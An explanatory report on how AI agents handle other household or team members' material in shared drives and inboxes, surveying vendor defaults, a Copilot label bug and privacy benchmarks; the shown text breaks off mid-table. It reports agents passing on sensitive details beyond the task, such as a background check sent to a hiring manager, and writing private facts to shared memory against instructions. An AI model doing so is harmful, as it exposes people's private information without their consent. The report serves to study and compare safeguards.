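# Redaction and notification defaults for AI agents in shared drives and inboxes

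## What is at stake when an agent works in a drive or inbox that several people fill?

An AI agent for files and mail searches, reads and acts in a person's documents and messages on that person's instruction. Many people keep these in places they share with others, such as a family's cloud drive, a team's support inbox or a manager's mailbox that an assistant may open. An agent working there for one person will come across material from the others. Redaction and notification defaults determine what it does with that material when it has no more specific instructions. It might leave the material out, mask part of it, ask somebody first, or tell somebody afterwards.

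This report uses an invented household as its running example. Ana, her husband Ben and their daughter Mia share a drive and an inbox with its own address. Ana is applying for a mortgage and asks her agent to gather everything for the application from both places. The agent retrieves 40 items.

| Contributor | Items | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 22 | payslips, tax returns, bank statements |
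| Ben | 12 | payslips, bank statements, a counselling invoice |
| Mia | 4 | payslips from a weekend job, a letter from her bank |
| A scanner account | 2 | two scanned letters, with no person's name in the record |

Ben forwarded the counselling invoice to the family inbox some months ago because he meant to claim the cost from the health insurer, and the family keeps its insurance papers there. He has not told Ana about the sessions. She could have opened the message at any time since, but had no reason to.

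All three are members of the shared space, meaning people with regular access to it, but each relates to the invoice differently. Ana is the requester, the member whose instruction the agent is carrying out. Ben is the contributor, the member who put the item there. The owner is whoever the storage service records as controlling the item. Ana registered the family's mail account, so she is the owner of Ben's invoice. The person described is whoever the item is about, which here is Ben again. If one line of the invoice charged for a session that Mia attended, she would also be a person described, even though she never touched the message. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) uses the term interdependent privacy for situations where other people can reveal someone's data without that person's knowledge or consent. Its test scenarios therefore list secondary subjects alongside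 the main one.

### How the agent comes to read the invoice

The agent works with Ana's rights to the family's papers and has none of its own. According to Google's help page *What controls Gemini's access to Workspace data*, Gemini has the same access to files, mail and calendars as its user, with a few exceptions such as mailboxes that someone else has delegated to that user. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude also mirrors the user's existing permissions, and OpenAI limits ChatGPT to what the connected Google account can open. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for document search inside organisations such as clinics, also makes it a principle that the assistant inherits the requester's permissions exactly and holds no credentials of its own.

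Inherited permissions keep Ana's agent out of Ben's personal mailbox, but they don't protect the invoice, because Ana may open everything in the family inbox. Thornton and colleagues aim to eliminate what they call over-retrieval, in which an assistant fetches whatever is relevant to a query rather than what the requester may see. By that definition, Ana's agent has not over-retrieved, since she may see all 40 items.

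A keyword search for "mortgage" would never have turned up a counselling invoice, but newer tools search by meaning. Microsoft's documentation for the index behind its Copilot assistant describes representing each text as a vector (a list of numbers) and placing texts with similar meanings close together. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor then also covers words like "elated" and "amazed". A mortgage application calls for evidence of income and regular outgoings, and a bill with Ben's name, a date and an amount on it could well sit close to "regular outgoings", whatever service it charges for. The search may also span several products. Google's Workspace Intelligence draws on mail, files, calendar and chat together, still within what the user may view, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026).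 Because an agent decides what to look for next as it works, nobody knows beforehand which documents it will retrieve, so neither Ben nor Ana could have reviewed them in advance.

The agent then combines what it found into one answer and can lose track of whose material is whose. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this weakness arises because developers train most language models on conversations with a single user, so the models do not learn to track who may have which information. The paper covers agents that take requests from several people in one session. Ana's agent has one requester and several contributors, which is somewhat easier, but it also needs to track who may have which information.

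An agent with one person's wide access can also expose private information to a group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a group channel and may disclose salaries that only the officer is allowed to see. OAuth, the usual protocol for giving software a person's access, handles one person's permissions at a time, and there is no standard method for working out what everyone in a channel is allowed to see. For connectors that a whole work channel shares, Anthropic advises administrators to set up a dedicated account that starts with no access, then share only the folders the agent needs with that account. A family could do the same, but it would first have to sort its papers, which is the chore Ana wanted to hand over.

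### Reading, showing and passing on

Ben might complain that the agent "leaked" his invoice, and he could mean any of three things. The agent may have read the invoice, adding its text to the material the model works from. It may have shown the invoice to Ana, in its answer or as a link in a list of sources. Or it may have passed the invoice to an outsider, for instance by attaching it to an email to the lender.

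When an agent reads a file, it leaves a copy of what it read, even if no person has learned anything yet. Anthropic stores the data that Claude retrieves through these connections with the chat, and Ana can remove it by deleting the chat. If she used ChatGPT with memory on, it could use eligible information from her connected Google apps to personalise later answers, so details from Ben's invoice might appear weeks after the mortgage was settled.

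Agents can open private files far more often than they disclose the contents. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system that several users' agents share. They planted private facts in files with neutral names (a half-filled loan application became "form.txt"), then measured separately how often an agent opened such a file and how often a planted fact later turned up in stored memory. With their system, agents opened a planted file in 11 to 26 per cent of attempts, while at most 0.02 per cent of checks found a private fact where other users could read it. The system is designed to route private material away from the shared store, so the low disclosure rate reflects that safeguard and is little evidence of how agents without one would behave.

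Whether the agent should show something to Ana depends on whether the task needs the information and whether she may see it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a test of shared agent systems, treats these as separate judgements. It also separates the parts of a single fact. Someone scheduling a meeting may need to know that a colleague is unavailable from 10 to 11, but doesn't need to know that the reason is a medical appointment. The invoice can be split in the same way. If the lender wants a list of household outgoings, it may need the sum, but it doesn't need the word "counselling".

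Passing the invoice to the lender is the hardest of the three events to undo. Permission to read something does not include permission to share it with a third party. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery request but not in a question to product support. In a demonstration by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a recruiter asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a candidate, using mail and documents. The agent found a sensitive background check and sent it to the hiring manager, though the update did not require it.

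By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, forwards or shares anything. In the household, however, it would ask Ana, who has 40 items to look through and may not know that one of them matters to Ben. Taking the invoice out of the bundle doesn't always keep the secret either. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents with access to mail, calendar and notes, lists three ways disclosures typically go wrong: the agent gives more detail than the task requires, shares with too wide an audience, or omits the fact but leaves enough context for the recipient to deduce it. Ben's bank statements, which the lender may well require, could list his payments to the counselling practice.

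### Why it can matter although Ana had access

The usual framework for such cases is contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Nissenbaum (2019), who originated the theory, argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that privacy means appropriate flow rather than secrecy, since families, hospitals and banks need information to flow in order to function. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on five facts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what condition it is shared. She calls the condition the transmission principle, and her examples include "in confidence", "with notice" and the consent of the person concerned.

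When Ben forwarded the invoice, he was both the sender and the subject, his household was the recipient, the information concerned his health, and the unspoken condition was that it would be used for an insurance claim. When the agent shows it to Ana as mortgage evidence, most of this stays the same, but the purpose changes. Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded that the theory should include use as another parameter, which would help in a case like this. If the invoice goes on to the lender, the recipient changes too, and few people would expect a counsellor's bill to reach a bank through the family inbox. The same comparison can't be made for the two scanned letters because their sender is unknown.

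Ana had every right to open the message, so one could object that the agent revealed nothing she could not have found herself. People have defended putting court records online in much the same way, because the paper files in the courthouse were already public. Nissenbaum answers them by comparing the whole flow of information before and after the change, not just whether the record was public. That answer helps Ben only to a point. He chose a shared inbox, he and Ana presumably pay some of the same bills, and the norms between spouses are much less settled than those of a court or a clinic. Nissenbaum's theory can't establish whether this couple treats counselling bills as private from each other, because, as Thornton and colleagues point out, applying it requires a norm that somebody else has to supply. A default amounts to a guess at that norm on behalf of people who have never stated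 one.

### Four defaults and three ways to compare them

Few studies test such defaults directly, so much of the evidence on the four defaults is indirect. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. It identifies 118 distinct cases of risk, only 32 of which came with a response that anyone had built or tested. Just 8 of the 123 roles it coded match Ben's position, that of someone who is involved through information in another person's mail or files.

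Contributor tagging gives each item a machine-readable label naming the member who contributed it. The invoice would carry the tag "Ben". A tag hides nothing by itself, so Ana would still see the counselling invoice, now with her husband's name beside it. The tag is useful because it lets the agent recognise other members' items, which it must do to apply any rule about them.

The agent can withhold other members' items, leaving them out of what it reads or shows, or redact them, showing them with some of the content masked. Withholding would keep the invoice out of Ana's answer altogether. Redaction might show her the date and the amount but mask the name of the practice and the type of service. The agent can also leave an item out silently or report that it has done so. If it says nothing, Ana won't know that anything is missing, but a line reading "one item from Ben withheld" may prompt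 her to ask what it was.

An agent that asks first requests approval before it reveals another member's item. If it asks Ben, he can refuse or allow only the amount, and Ana waits until he replies.

With notification afterwards, the agent acts first, then tells the affected member what it read or revealed. Ben would learn that Ana has seen the invoice. He could talk to her about it, or ask her to keep it from the lender if it hasn't been sent yet, but he couldn't make her forget it.

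All four defaults restrict only the agent, so Ana can still open the inbox and look. Thornton and colleagues assume that everyone acts in good faith and address only inadvertent disclosure, and Gupta and colleagues also measure unintended leaks. The defaults similarly protect Ben from an accident but do little to protect him from a determined spouse.

We can compare them on three measures. The first is usefulness to the requester, meaning whether Ana ends up with a complete application. A rule that withholds everything without her name on it would remove 18 of the 40 items, including Ben's payslips, and a lender assessing a joint application would send it back. Thornton and colleagues call such a wrongful refusal an over-block, and under contextual integrity they count it as a norm violation, as they do a wrongful disclosure.

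Friction is the work and delay that a default causes, and it affects everyone. If the agent asked about each item separately, Ben would get 12 requests and Mia would get 4, for a task that neither of them started. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests can interrupt a task and shift work onto other people. They want evaluations to record how often systems ask and how long people wait.

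The last measure is how much a default depends on correct contributor information. Suppose one of the scanned letters came from Ben's doctor but has no recorded contributor, and the system treats such items as the requester's own. A system that withholds other people's items would then release the letter, and one that asks for approval or sends notices would not contact Ben. Thornton and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own design, which applies wrong labels as exactly as correct ones. In the household, only 2 of 40 items lack a recorded contributor, but real drives and inboxes may have much poorer records.

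## What do current assistants do by default with other members' files and mail?

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple offer assistants that read people's files and mail, but none documents a default that treats Ben's items differently because Ben contributed them. Like the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic products already described, Microsoft's Copilot and the agents built on it can use only what the requester has permission to open. The vendors make different exceptions, most of which take effect only if a file's owner or an administrator has changed a setting.

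### Google

Gemini excludes delegated mailboxes, so if Ben let Ana open his personal Gmail while he was travelling, Gemini would still answer her only from her own inbox. Gemini also can't use a Drive file whose owner doesn't let the user download, copy and print it, which is the only other exception listed on Google's undated help page.

Neither exception protects the counselling invoice. It is in the family inbox, and Gemini treats the mail there as Ana's because she registered the account. If Ben and Mia open the inbox as delegates, the exception stops Gemini from reading the invoice for Ben, who put it there, but not for Ana.

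The setting behind the exception for Drive files restricts people as well as software. Ben could use it to keep Gemini away from the payslips he owns in the family drive, but then Ana couldn't download or print them for the lender.

Google also runs a server through which AI agents can reach Drive. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. According to Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility*, an agent can use a file only if all of these conditions hold:

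- The organisation has switched on Google Drive.
- The requester has at least permission to read the file.
- No setting prevents downloading, copying or printing. An organisation's data loss prevention rules, which stop software from handling sensitive material, count only if they impose this kind of restriction.
- Any rules about the circumstances of access, such as which device someone is using, permit a download. If the agent is working in the background and the server lacks that information, the file fails the check.
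- Nobody has encrypted the file on their own side, which would make it unreadable to the agent.
- The file is not in the bin, and nothing has marked it as spam or malware.

An agent may see a folder's name and other details, but each file inside has to pass these checks separately. None of the checks depends on who uploaded the file.

If the agent requests a barred file directly, the server returns an error message stating that the item is ineligible for use with generative AI. If the agent runs a search or asks for a list, the server omits the file from the results without notice. Google acknowledges that a user may therefore see a file in Drive that the agent cannot find.

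Ana's agent would begin with a search, and the results would usually omit restricted files without notice. If Ben had restricted one of his payslips, the agent would have no sign that it existed and couldn't warn Ana that her application was incomplete. The agent would get the error only if it already had a reference to the file, such as a link in an email.

### Microsoft

In September 2025, Microsoft began letting people with delegate access to someone else's mailbox use Copilot on the messages in it, and turned the feature on by default for everyone eligible. At first, users had to name the mailbox in their request. Microsoft's *Use Copilot in shared mailboxes and delegate mailboxes* includes a sample prompt asking for a summary of the recent emails in a named person's mailbox.

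Microsoft (2026) announced on 6 March that Copilot Chat would work in shared and delegated mailboxes in Outlook, with a rollout from early April to early June and no action required from administrators. Users no longer have to name the mailbox, because Copilot answers from whichever one is open, as if it were their own. Microsoft says the feature is meant to help executive assistants, support desks, and HR and finance teams. Someone who opens the HR inbox to check one holiday request can now ask Copilot to summarise the past month's mail, and the summary may well include other employees' sick notes.

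Copilot can use only what existing permissions allow. In Outlook it also follows permissions for single folders, so a delegate who may open only the "Travel" folder gets answers from that folder. Microsoft's help page used to list calendar summaries in delegated mailboxes as a planned feature, but within the year it was updated to describe them as working. Copilot still can't send or delete mail or schedule meetings in these mailboxes, though Microsoft lists all three as coming soon.

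The owner of a delegated mailbox is unlikely to notice when a delegate uses Copilot on it. Copilot saves each conversation to the account of the person who asked, and other people using the mailbox can't see it. This keeps the person's questions private from colleagues, but it also leaves no sign in the mailbox that a delegate had it summarised, and Microsoft doesn't describe any notice to the owner.

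The employer may have a record of Copilot use. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting Audit Events for Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes an audit log that records Copilot use in various apps, but not in Outlook, where these mailboxes are. The guide is undated, and Microsoft may have added Outlook since. Even a complete log would inform administrators, not the person whose mail Copilot accessed.

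Microsoft instead asks employers to tell people beforehand. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft advised them to make sure that anyone granting delegate access knows what delegates can now do with Copilot, and to tell owners and users of shared mailboxes that anyone with access can have Copilot analyse the mail. An owner may therefore get one general notice that this is possible, but won't be notified when someone does it.

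Microsoft has given blunter advice about a different type of agent. Copilot borrows the requester's permissions, but an agent in the company's Agent 365 programme can have a user account of its own, and people can add it to channels, group chats and email threads. Anyone who copies such an agent into an email gives it the whole thread and its attachments. "Treat agents as public collaborators and share content with caution," Microsoft advised in its early documentation. It warned that an agent might repeat material to people who had no access to the original, whatever permissions or sensitivity labels the material carried. (A sensitivity label is a marking such as "confidential" that an organisation attaches to a file or message.)

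Microsoft rewrote this guidance for a preview in May 2026 and dropped the phrase about public collaborators. The new version puts more weight on controls. In its example, Microsoft trims a sales agent's context before the model receives it, so that unrelated deals stay out of a reply to a customer. Microsoft still warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can talk to such an agent may get answers based on everything it can access.

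Advice to share with caution also puts the burden on contributors when they share. Ben forwarded his invoice months before Ana gave an agent any work, and he was thinking about an insurance claim.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple

Since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), so Ana could search her own mail and the family inbox in one conversation. The default permission setting is "Allow low-risk actions". For example, ChatGPT uses connected health data whenever it is relevant and asks only before a sensitive step, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

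ChatGPT can also start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. If Ana had set up such a task to sort household bills, it could have processed Ben's invoice before anyone in the family opened the message.

OpenAI's group features treat what a member has put into the shared space differently from what remains in that member's own account. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on anything in a shared project, including members' chats and uploaded files. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), which suggests group chats for families as well as friends and colleagues, says that ChatGPT never shares a participant's personal memory with the others in the chat. Ben sent his invoice to the family himself, so this distinction doesn't protect it.

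Claude's defaults are more cautious, though it also asks only the requester for approval. Anthropic states that Claude retrieves the minimum information it needs. Claude's answers cite the emails and documents behind them, with links where available. That is useful to Ana, but an answer that uses only the invoice amount could still lead her to the message. Claude can read details about Gmail attachments but not their contents. If the practice had sent its bill as a PDF, Claude would miss the text but might still see a file name containing "counselling".

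Anthropic has two further defaults for groups. Users can add files from Google Drive to a private project but not to a shared one. When Claude works in a team's channel, it can use a member's own Google connection only for that member's tasks, and only after the member has allowed it. Both defaults keep one person's private access from extending to a group. Ben has the reverse problem, because Ana's private access already includes his invoice.

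Withdrawing access later would only partly help him. When a user loses access to a Drive document, Claude removes the preview from earlier chats but keeps the conversation, including whatever it wrote about the document.

Apple's documentation has the least information on shared material. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, an assistant that finds things across a user's messages, emails and photos, with a beta release planned for later in the year. Apple promises that personal data sent to its servers for processing isn't stored there and that nobody, including Apple, can access it. This protects the family from outsiders, but Ben is concerned about what Siri shows Ana on her own phone. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, explains how to stop Siri from using information from a chosen app, but it doesn't describe a way to exclude a particular person's items or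 mention shared folders. The app setting is on Ana's phone, so Ben would have to ask her to change it.

### Does any product use the contributor?

All five vendors restrict the assistant to items that permissions allow. They also offer various ways to keep a permitted item from the assistant, and different people manage these controls.

| Vendor | What can keep an item from the assistant | Who controls it |
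|---|---|---|
| Google | A bar on downloading, copying and printing a Drive file | The file's owner or an administrator |
| Google | The item's place in a delegated Gmail mailbox | Nobody; the exclusion is built in |
| Microsoft | Mailbox and folder permissions; sensitivity labels | Whoever grants access; the organisation |
| OpenAI | Restrictions by shared drive, site, team or sensitivity label | Administrators of a work account |
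| Anthropic | Switching off a connector | The requester or the organisation |
| Apple | Excluding an app | The requester |

The right-hand column includes the contributor only when the contributor is also the owner or the person who granted access. Several of the controls are available only to organisations. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, for instance, lists the restriction on shared drives for Enterprise workspaces, which a family is unlikely to have.

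OpenAI comes closest to tagging files by contributor. In September 2026 it began letting users share folders from their ChatGPT file library. A file uploaded to someone else's folder belongs to the folder's owner, but OpenAI records who uploaded it. OpenAI describes no rule that uses this record to withhold a file, ask the uploader or send a notice. If the owner removes the uploader from the folder, the file stays there and the uploader can no longer open it.

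Some products can also filter by sender. OpenAI says that users can limit a ChatGPT task that responds to new Gmail messages to certain senders. Ana might use this to have every message from her bank summarised. The filter lets the requester choose which messages the agent works on, but gives the sender no control. It shows that an agent can act on a sender's name when the mail system supplies one, so technical limits are unlikely to be the only reason there is no contributor rule.

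### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Labels are the most developed of these controls, but in early 2026 they failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Organisations can set a policy that stops Copilot Chat from processing mail with certain sensitivity labels. On 21 January customers reported that it was summarising such mail anyway. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, attributing the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders seemed unaffected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

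Microsoft fixed the Copilot bug with an update for customers worldwide. A spokesperson told ITPro that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see," but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected messages (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

The reply is accurate about access. Microsoft said the affected messages were written by the user and stored in the user's own folders, and people may read their own sent mail. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* pointed out that the two folders presumably contained entire threads, including messages from other people. If Ben writes to Ana in confidence and she replies, her Sent Items may well contain his message, quoted below hers. Even then, the fault gave her nothing new to read, because she had already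 received his message.

But the customers had set the policy to keep Copilot from processing messages that their staff were free to open, and it did not work for those two folders. Microsoft's statement addressed who could read the mail, which was not the customers' complaint. The fault matters for any default based on tags, because a correct label does not protect a message in a folder where the software ignores it. A rule about Ben's items would have to work everywhere copies of them collect.

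### Does access settle what an agent may show?

All these products follow the principle that if someone may open an item, their assistant may bring it to their attention. This rule has considerable advantages. It is easy to state and check, and the agent gives nobody new rights. If Ben wants to keep something from Ana, he can store it where neither she nor her agent has access. A rule that bound only the agent might give him false confidence, since Ana could still come across the invoice while looking for something else. Vendors also do not have to guess what spouses or colleagues regard as private. In keeping with this principle, Microsoft advised organisations to review their mailbox and folder permissions when it announced Copilot for shared mailboxes.

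The main objection is that people decide what to share based partly on what others are likely to look at, not just on permissions. The family inbox may contain thousands of messages, and Ben could reasonably expect that Ana would never open an old one about a bill he was handling himself. An agent that searches the whole inbox by meaning removes that protection, even though no permissions have changed. Microsoft lists "surfacing old or forgotten content" among the risks of sharing material with agents, but this is weak support because it is a single line without figures and concerns agents that have their own accounts.

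An ordinary search exposes an item to somebody who is already looking for something like it. Ana's agent chooses its own searches, so it can show her the invoice even if she had no curiosity about it. A defender of the principle can correctly answer that Ana could have searched for "Ben invoice" herself at any time in the past few months, but she would have needed a reason to.

Google and Microsoft have both shipped products that separate permission to open an item from permission to have an AI process it. Gemini doesn't process delegated mail, even though its user has every right to read it, and Microsoft built a policy for keeping Copilot from processing mail that staff may open. Google gives no reason for its exclusion, which may be technical rather than about privacy.

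Access is a better test of what an assistant should show someone when people can set it for individual folders or messages. An HR department can move sick notes to a folder that only two people may open, and Copilot in Outlook will follow that permission. In the family inbox, anyone who can open the account can open every message. To keep the invoice from Ana's agent, Ben would have had to leave it out of the inbox, where the family keeps its insurance papers.

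## How much of other members' information gets out without such defaults?

The evidence comes from an older study and several tests from 2026. The study measured how much access the apps people connect to Google Drive have to files those people share with others. The tests gave AI agents everyday chores and made-up private facts, then counted the facts that ended up where they didn't belong.

### Exposure through other people's apps

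People were giving outside software access to each other's files well before they had AI agents. Cloud drives let users connect apps for jobs such as signing a contract or cropping a photo, and many of these apps request access to the whole drive. If Ana connects such an app, its vendor can also reach every file that Ben has shared with her. Harkous and Aberer (2017) pointed out in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* that storage services gave people in Ben's position no control over this, and set out to measure the exposure.

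They looked at every vendor that could open any of a user's files, worked out what share of the files each vendor could reach, and added up the shares:

$$\text{exposure of user } u = \sum_{v} \frac{|F_{u,v}|}{|F_u|}$$

Here $F_u$ is the set of the user's files and $F_{u,v}$ is the subset that vendor $v$ can reach. Suppose Ben has 100 files and shares 30 of them with Ana. He has given one vendor access to all his files, which adds 1.0 to his exposure. Ana has connected apps from two other vendors that can each reach the 30 shared files, so each adds 0.3. Ben's exposure is 1.6, and 0.6 of it comes from Ana's choices.

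The data covered 183 Google Drive users, who had installed 131 apps from 99 vendors. The median user had 67 files, shared about 18 per cent of them and had authorised one vendor. Among users who shared at least 5 per cent of their files, median exposure from collaborators' choices was 39 per cent higher than from their own. Among those who shared at least 60 per cent, the gap was 523 per cent.

These figures are partly simulated because Harkous and Aberer did not know which apps the collaborators had installed, so they assigned each one the apps of a random user from the dataset. It's also hard to say how exposed a family would be. Ana, Ben and Mia share a large part of their files, which raises their exposure, but each has only two collaborators, which lowers it. The measure counts a file as exposed if a vendor could open it, even if the vendor never does, and gives a counselling invoice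 the same weight as a holiday photo.

In a second part of the study, 141 people recruited online chose between apps in a role-playing exercise. One group saw Google's usual permission screen. The other saw the same screen with an extra line giving the percentage of their files that the app's vendor could already reach. When a friend had already installed one of the two suitable apps, 52.8 per cent of the first group and 88.4 per cent of the second chose that app. When two friends had installed different apps, 44.4 per cent of the first group and 82.6 per cent of the second chose the one whose vendor could already reach more of their files. People in the first group who followed a friend's choice gave reasons such as compatibility, and none mentioned privacy.

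One line of information therefore changed which app people chose, at least among imaginary apps without ratings or reviews. But that line described the chooser's own files, so the result isn't evidence that Ana would pick a different app after learning how much of Ben's material it could reach.

Afterwards, about nine in ten participants wanted to be notified when a friend installed an app that could read their shared files. Fewer, 75 to 78 per cent, were happy for a collaborator to be notified when they installed such an app themselves.

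### Agents that serve a whole team

An app vendor with access to Ben's files may never look at them, but an agent reads what it finds and uses it to write an answer. Gupta and colleagues tested what happens to private facts in that process with PiSAs, a benchmark of 265 invented workplace scenarios in fields such as IT, healthcare and aviation. In each scenario, one member of a team is responsible for a decision, such as who takes on a piece of work or whether a patient can go home, and colleagues hold relevant facts. Fixed rules determine the correct decision, and an agent can always reach it without using anything private.

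The researchers labelled every fact by whether the task needs it and who may see it, the two judgements described earlier. This let them count two mistakes separately. Inappropriate use is when an agent uses a fact that the decision doesn't need, and cross-user exposure is when it lets a fact reach someone who shouldn't have it.

Gupta and colleagues compared three designs. In the simplest, one agent sees everyone's information. In the other two, each person has an agent that starts with only that person's information, and the agents exchange messages either through a coordinator or directly. The researchers tested all three designs with eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives averages across the eight models.

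| Design | Inappropriate use | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions | Cross-user exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | 36.8% | 96% | 72% | 100% by construction |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 70% | 49% | 15% |
| Separate agents that talk directly | 19.0% | 57% | 53% | 16% |

The agents produced these results under a strict instruction to share the absolute minimum and put privacy first. When each model ran as a single agent, GPT-6 Astra used 19.3 per cent of the inappropriate facts and Kimi K2.5 used 49.5 per cent.

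Two scoring choices make the rates higher than they would be for a typical run. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked even once. They also scored the summary of facts that the agent wrote before deciding, so a fact could count even if the final answer left it out. They defend the first choice because people use such a system repeatedly, and each use is another chance for the same fact to leak. That seems fair for an assistant a family uses every day, but it means 36.8 per cent is not the chance of a leak in one request.

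The 100 per cent in the last column is true by definition. Because everyone shares the single agent, the researchers count every fact that should stay hidden from somebody as exposed before the agent has written anything. Ben therefore can't use the figure to judge how likely such an agent is to show his invoice to Ana.

Of the three designs, the single agent is closest to Ana's, which can read the whole inbox. Separate agents leaked less, but largely because they shared less of everything. In the household, a separate agent for Ben would hold his payslips and share them on request. Judging by the middle column, a good part of Ana's application would probably be missing.

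### Leaks that move into memory

Gupta and colleagues also gave the agents a shared memory, where every agent could read and write notes. With a coordinator and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, this appeared to improve most measures. Messages exchanged per run fell from 12.7 to 5.7, the share of needed facts the agents gathered rose from 58.9 to 66.4 per cent, and inappropriate use fell from 16.1 to 12.4 per cent.

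Cross-user exposure, however, rose from 11.0 to 34.8 per cent. The agents no longer had to ask each other for facts because they found them in the shared store, including facts that some agents shouldn't have had. Agents had stored those facts despite an instruction to write only what every team member may see. When each agent kept private notes, exposure stayed at 10.1 per cent, but the agents gathered slightly fewer of the needed facts than with no memory.

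Someone who checked only the messages between agents would have concluded that shared memory improved privacy. Private facts surfaced far less often in Wang and colleagues' shared memory, which separates out private material before saving it. The two tests count different things, but the contrast suggests that telling an agent to be careful is a poor substitute for that step. In a family, the equivalent risk is that an agent saves notes about the mortgage where it can use them to answer later requests from any of the three members.

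### Private details leak along with relevant facts

The most useful result for shared drives concerns the kind of fact that leaks. Gupta and colleagues planted three kinds of fact that the agent should leave out:

- **Unrelated personal facts** have nothing to do with the task. In Ana's case, an email about Mia's holiday plans would be one.
- **Attached private details** come in the same passage as something the task needs. The type of service on Ben's invoice would be one.
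- **Distractors** look relevant but should play no part in the decision. An email in which Ben grumbles about his job might seem to bear on a mortgage, though no lender has asked for it.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, unrelated personal facts leaked in 0.2 per cent of cases, attached private details in 35.7 per cent and distractors in 42.9 per cent. Across all models and designs, the averages were 1.6, 35.9 and 53.0 per cent, so the pattern isn't limited to one model. Leakage varied by task, and 82.9 per cent of the attached details leaked when agents assigned software work to a team.

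The agent is therefore unlikely to reveal Ben's information that is unrelated to Ana's request, but it is more likely to reveal the one private line in the invoice. Telling an agent to stick to the task doesn't help much, because the invoice is arguably part of the task.

Some people would accept some of the leaks that the benchmark counts. Gupta and colleagues asked IT specialists to judge 600 of the facts, with three people judging each one. In 86.5 per cent of cases, the majority agreed with the benchmark's label on whether the fact was acceptable to use. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority considered the fact acceptable to use but the benchmark's label was "unacceptable". Many of these were relevant facts with a private detail attached, the category that matters most for the invoice.

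### Warnings, safe wording and filters

The researchers then tested what would stop an attached detail from leaking. They had a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, assign software work, and varied only how they presented the facts. Some versions added a warning that the details were sensitive but the resulting constraint might matter. Others supplied a safe wording, which gave the hours when a colleague was unavailable but not the medical reason.

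| What the agent received | Inappropriate use | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The facts alone | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| A warning | 16.5% | 29.3% |
| A safe wording | 4.9% | 42.7% |
| A warning and a safe wording | 5.9% | 49.3% |

The warning made almost no difference, since the change is well within the margin of error. The safe wording cut inappropriate use by nearly three quarters, and the agent still gathered about 57 per cent of the needed facts in every version. But somebody has to write the safe wording in advance, which requires knowing which part of the fact the task needs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the agent was supposed to make this judgement itself. A contributor tag reading "Ben" is more like the warning than the safe wording, because it marks an item as needing care without specifying what to leave out.

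The study also tested two filters that check or rewrite what the agent has gathered before it goes any further. Both cut inappropriate use to about 6 per cent, from 24.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the main experiment. The share of needed facts fell from 97 per cent to 75 per cent with one filter and 78 per cent with the other.

The filters may have helped less than this suggests. The researchers tested them on a sample of scenarios. When they ran the same model on 36 scenarios with the same strict instruction but no filter, inappropriate use was only 6.5 per cent and the agent gathered 81.4 per cent of the needed facts. If the two samples were similar, the filters prevented almost no inappropriate use beyond what the instruction already prevented, and they lost some useful facts. Without any privacy instruction, inappropriate use was 20.0 per cent with no filter and 16.1 or 17.7 per cent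 with one, a modest improvement.

A small model that other researchers had trained to respect contextual integrity did worse, using 76.2 per cent of the inappropriate facts when it worked as the single agent.

### What agents put in messages to others

Three further tests examine what an agent passes on when it writes to someone for its user. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has 125 office cases in which an agent searches one employee's mail, chats and meeting notes, then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a peer, another department or an outsider. The standard setup includes four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. A language model simulates the mail and chat software, producing the documents as the agent requests them.

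Guo and colleagues, whose demonstration with a recruiter's background check appeared earlier, tested 12 agents on their benchmark, AgentCIScope. Its 936 tasks use working copies of 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs and Slack. Each agent paired one of eight models with one of four frameworks, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

The test in *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) comes closest to home life. It covers computer-use agents, which can operate a person's applications through the screen, in a workspace with a messenger, calendar, maps, to-do list, shop and code editor. For the main comparison, the researchers gave 15 agents the contents of these applications as text and examined the message, calendar entry or note that each one produced.

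| Test | Size | Tested | Cases with at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 cases | 9 models | 15.8% to 50.9% |
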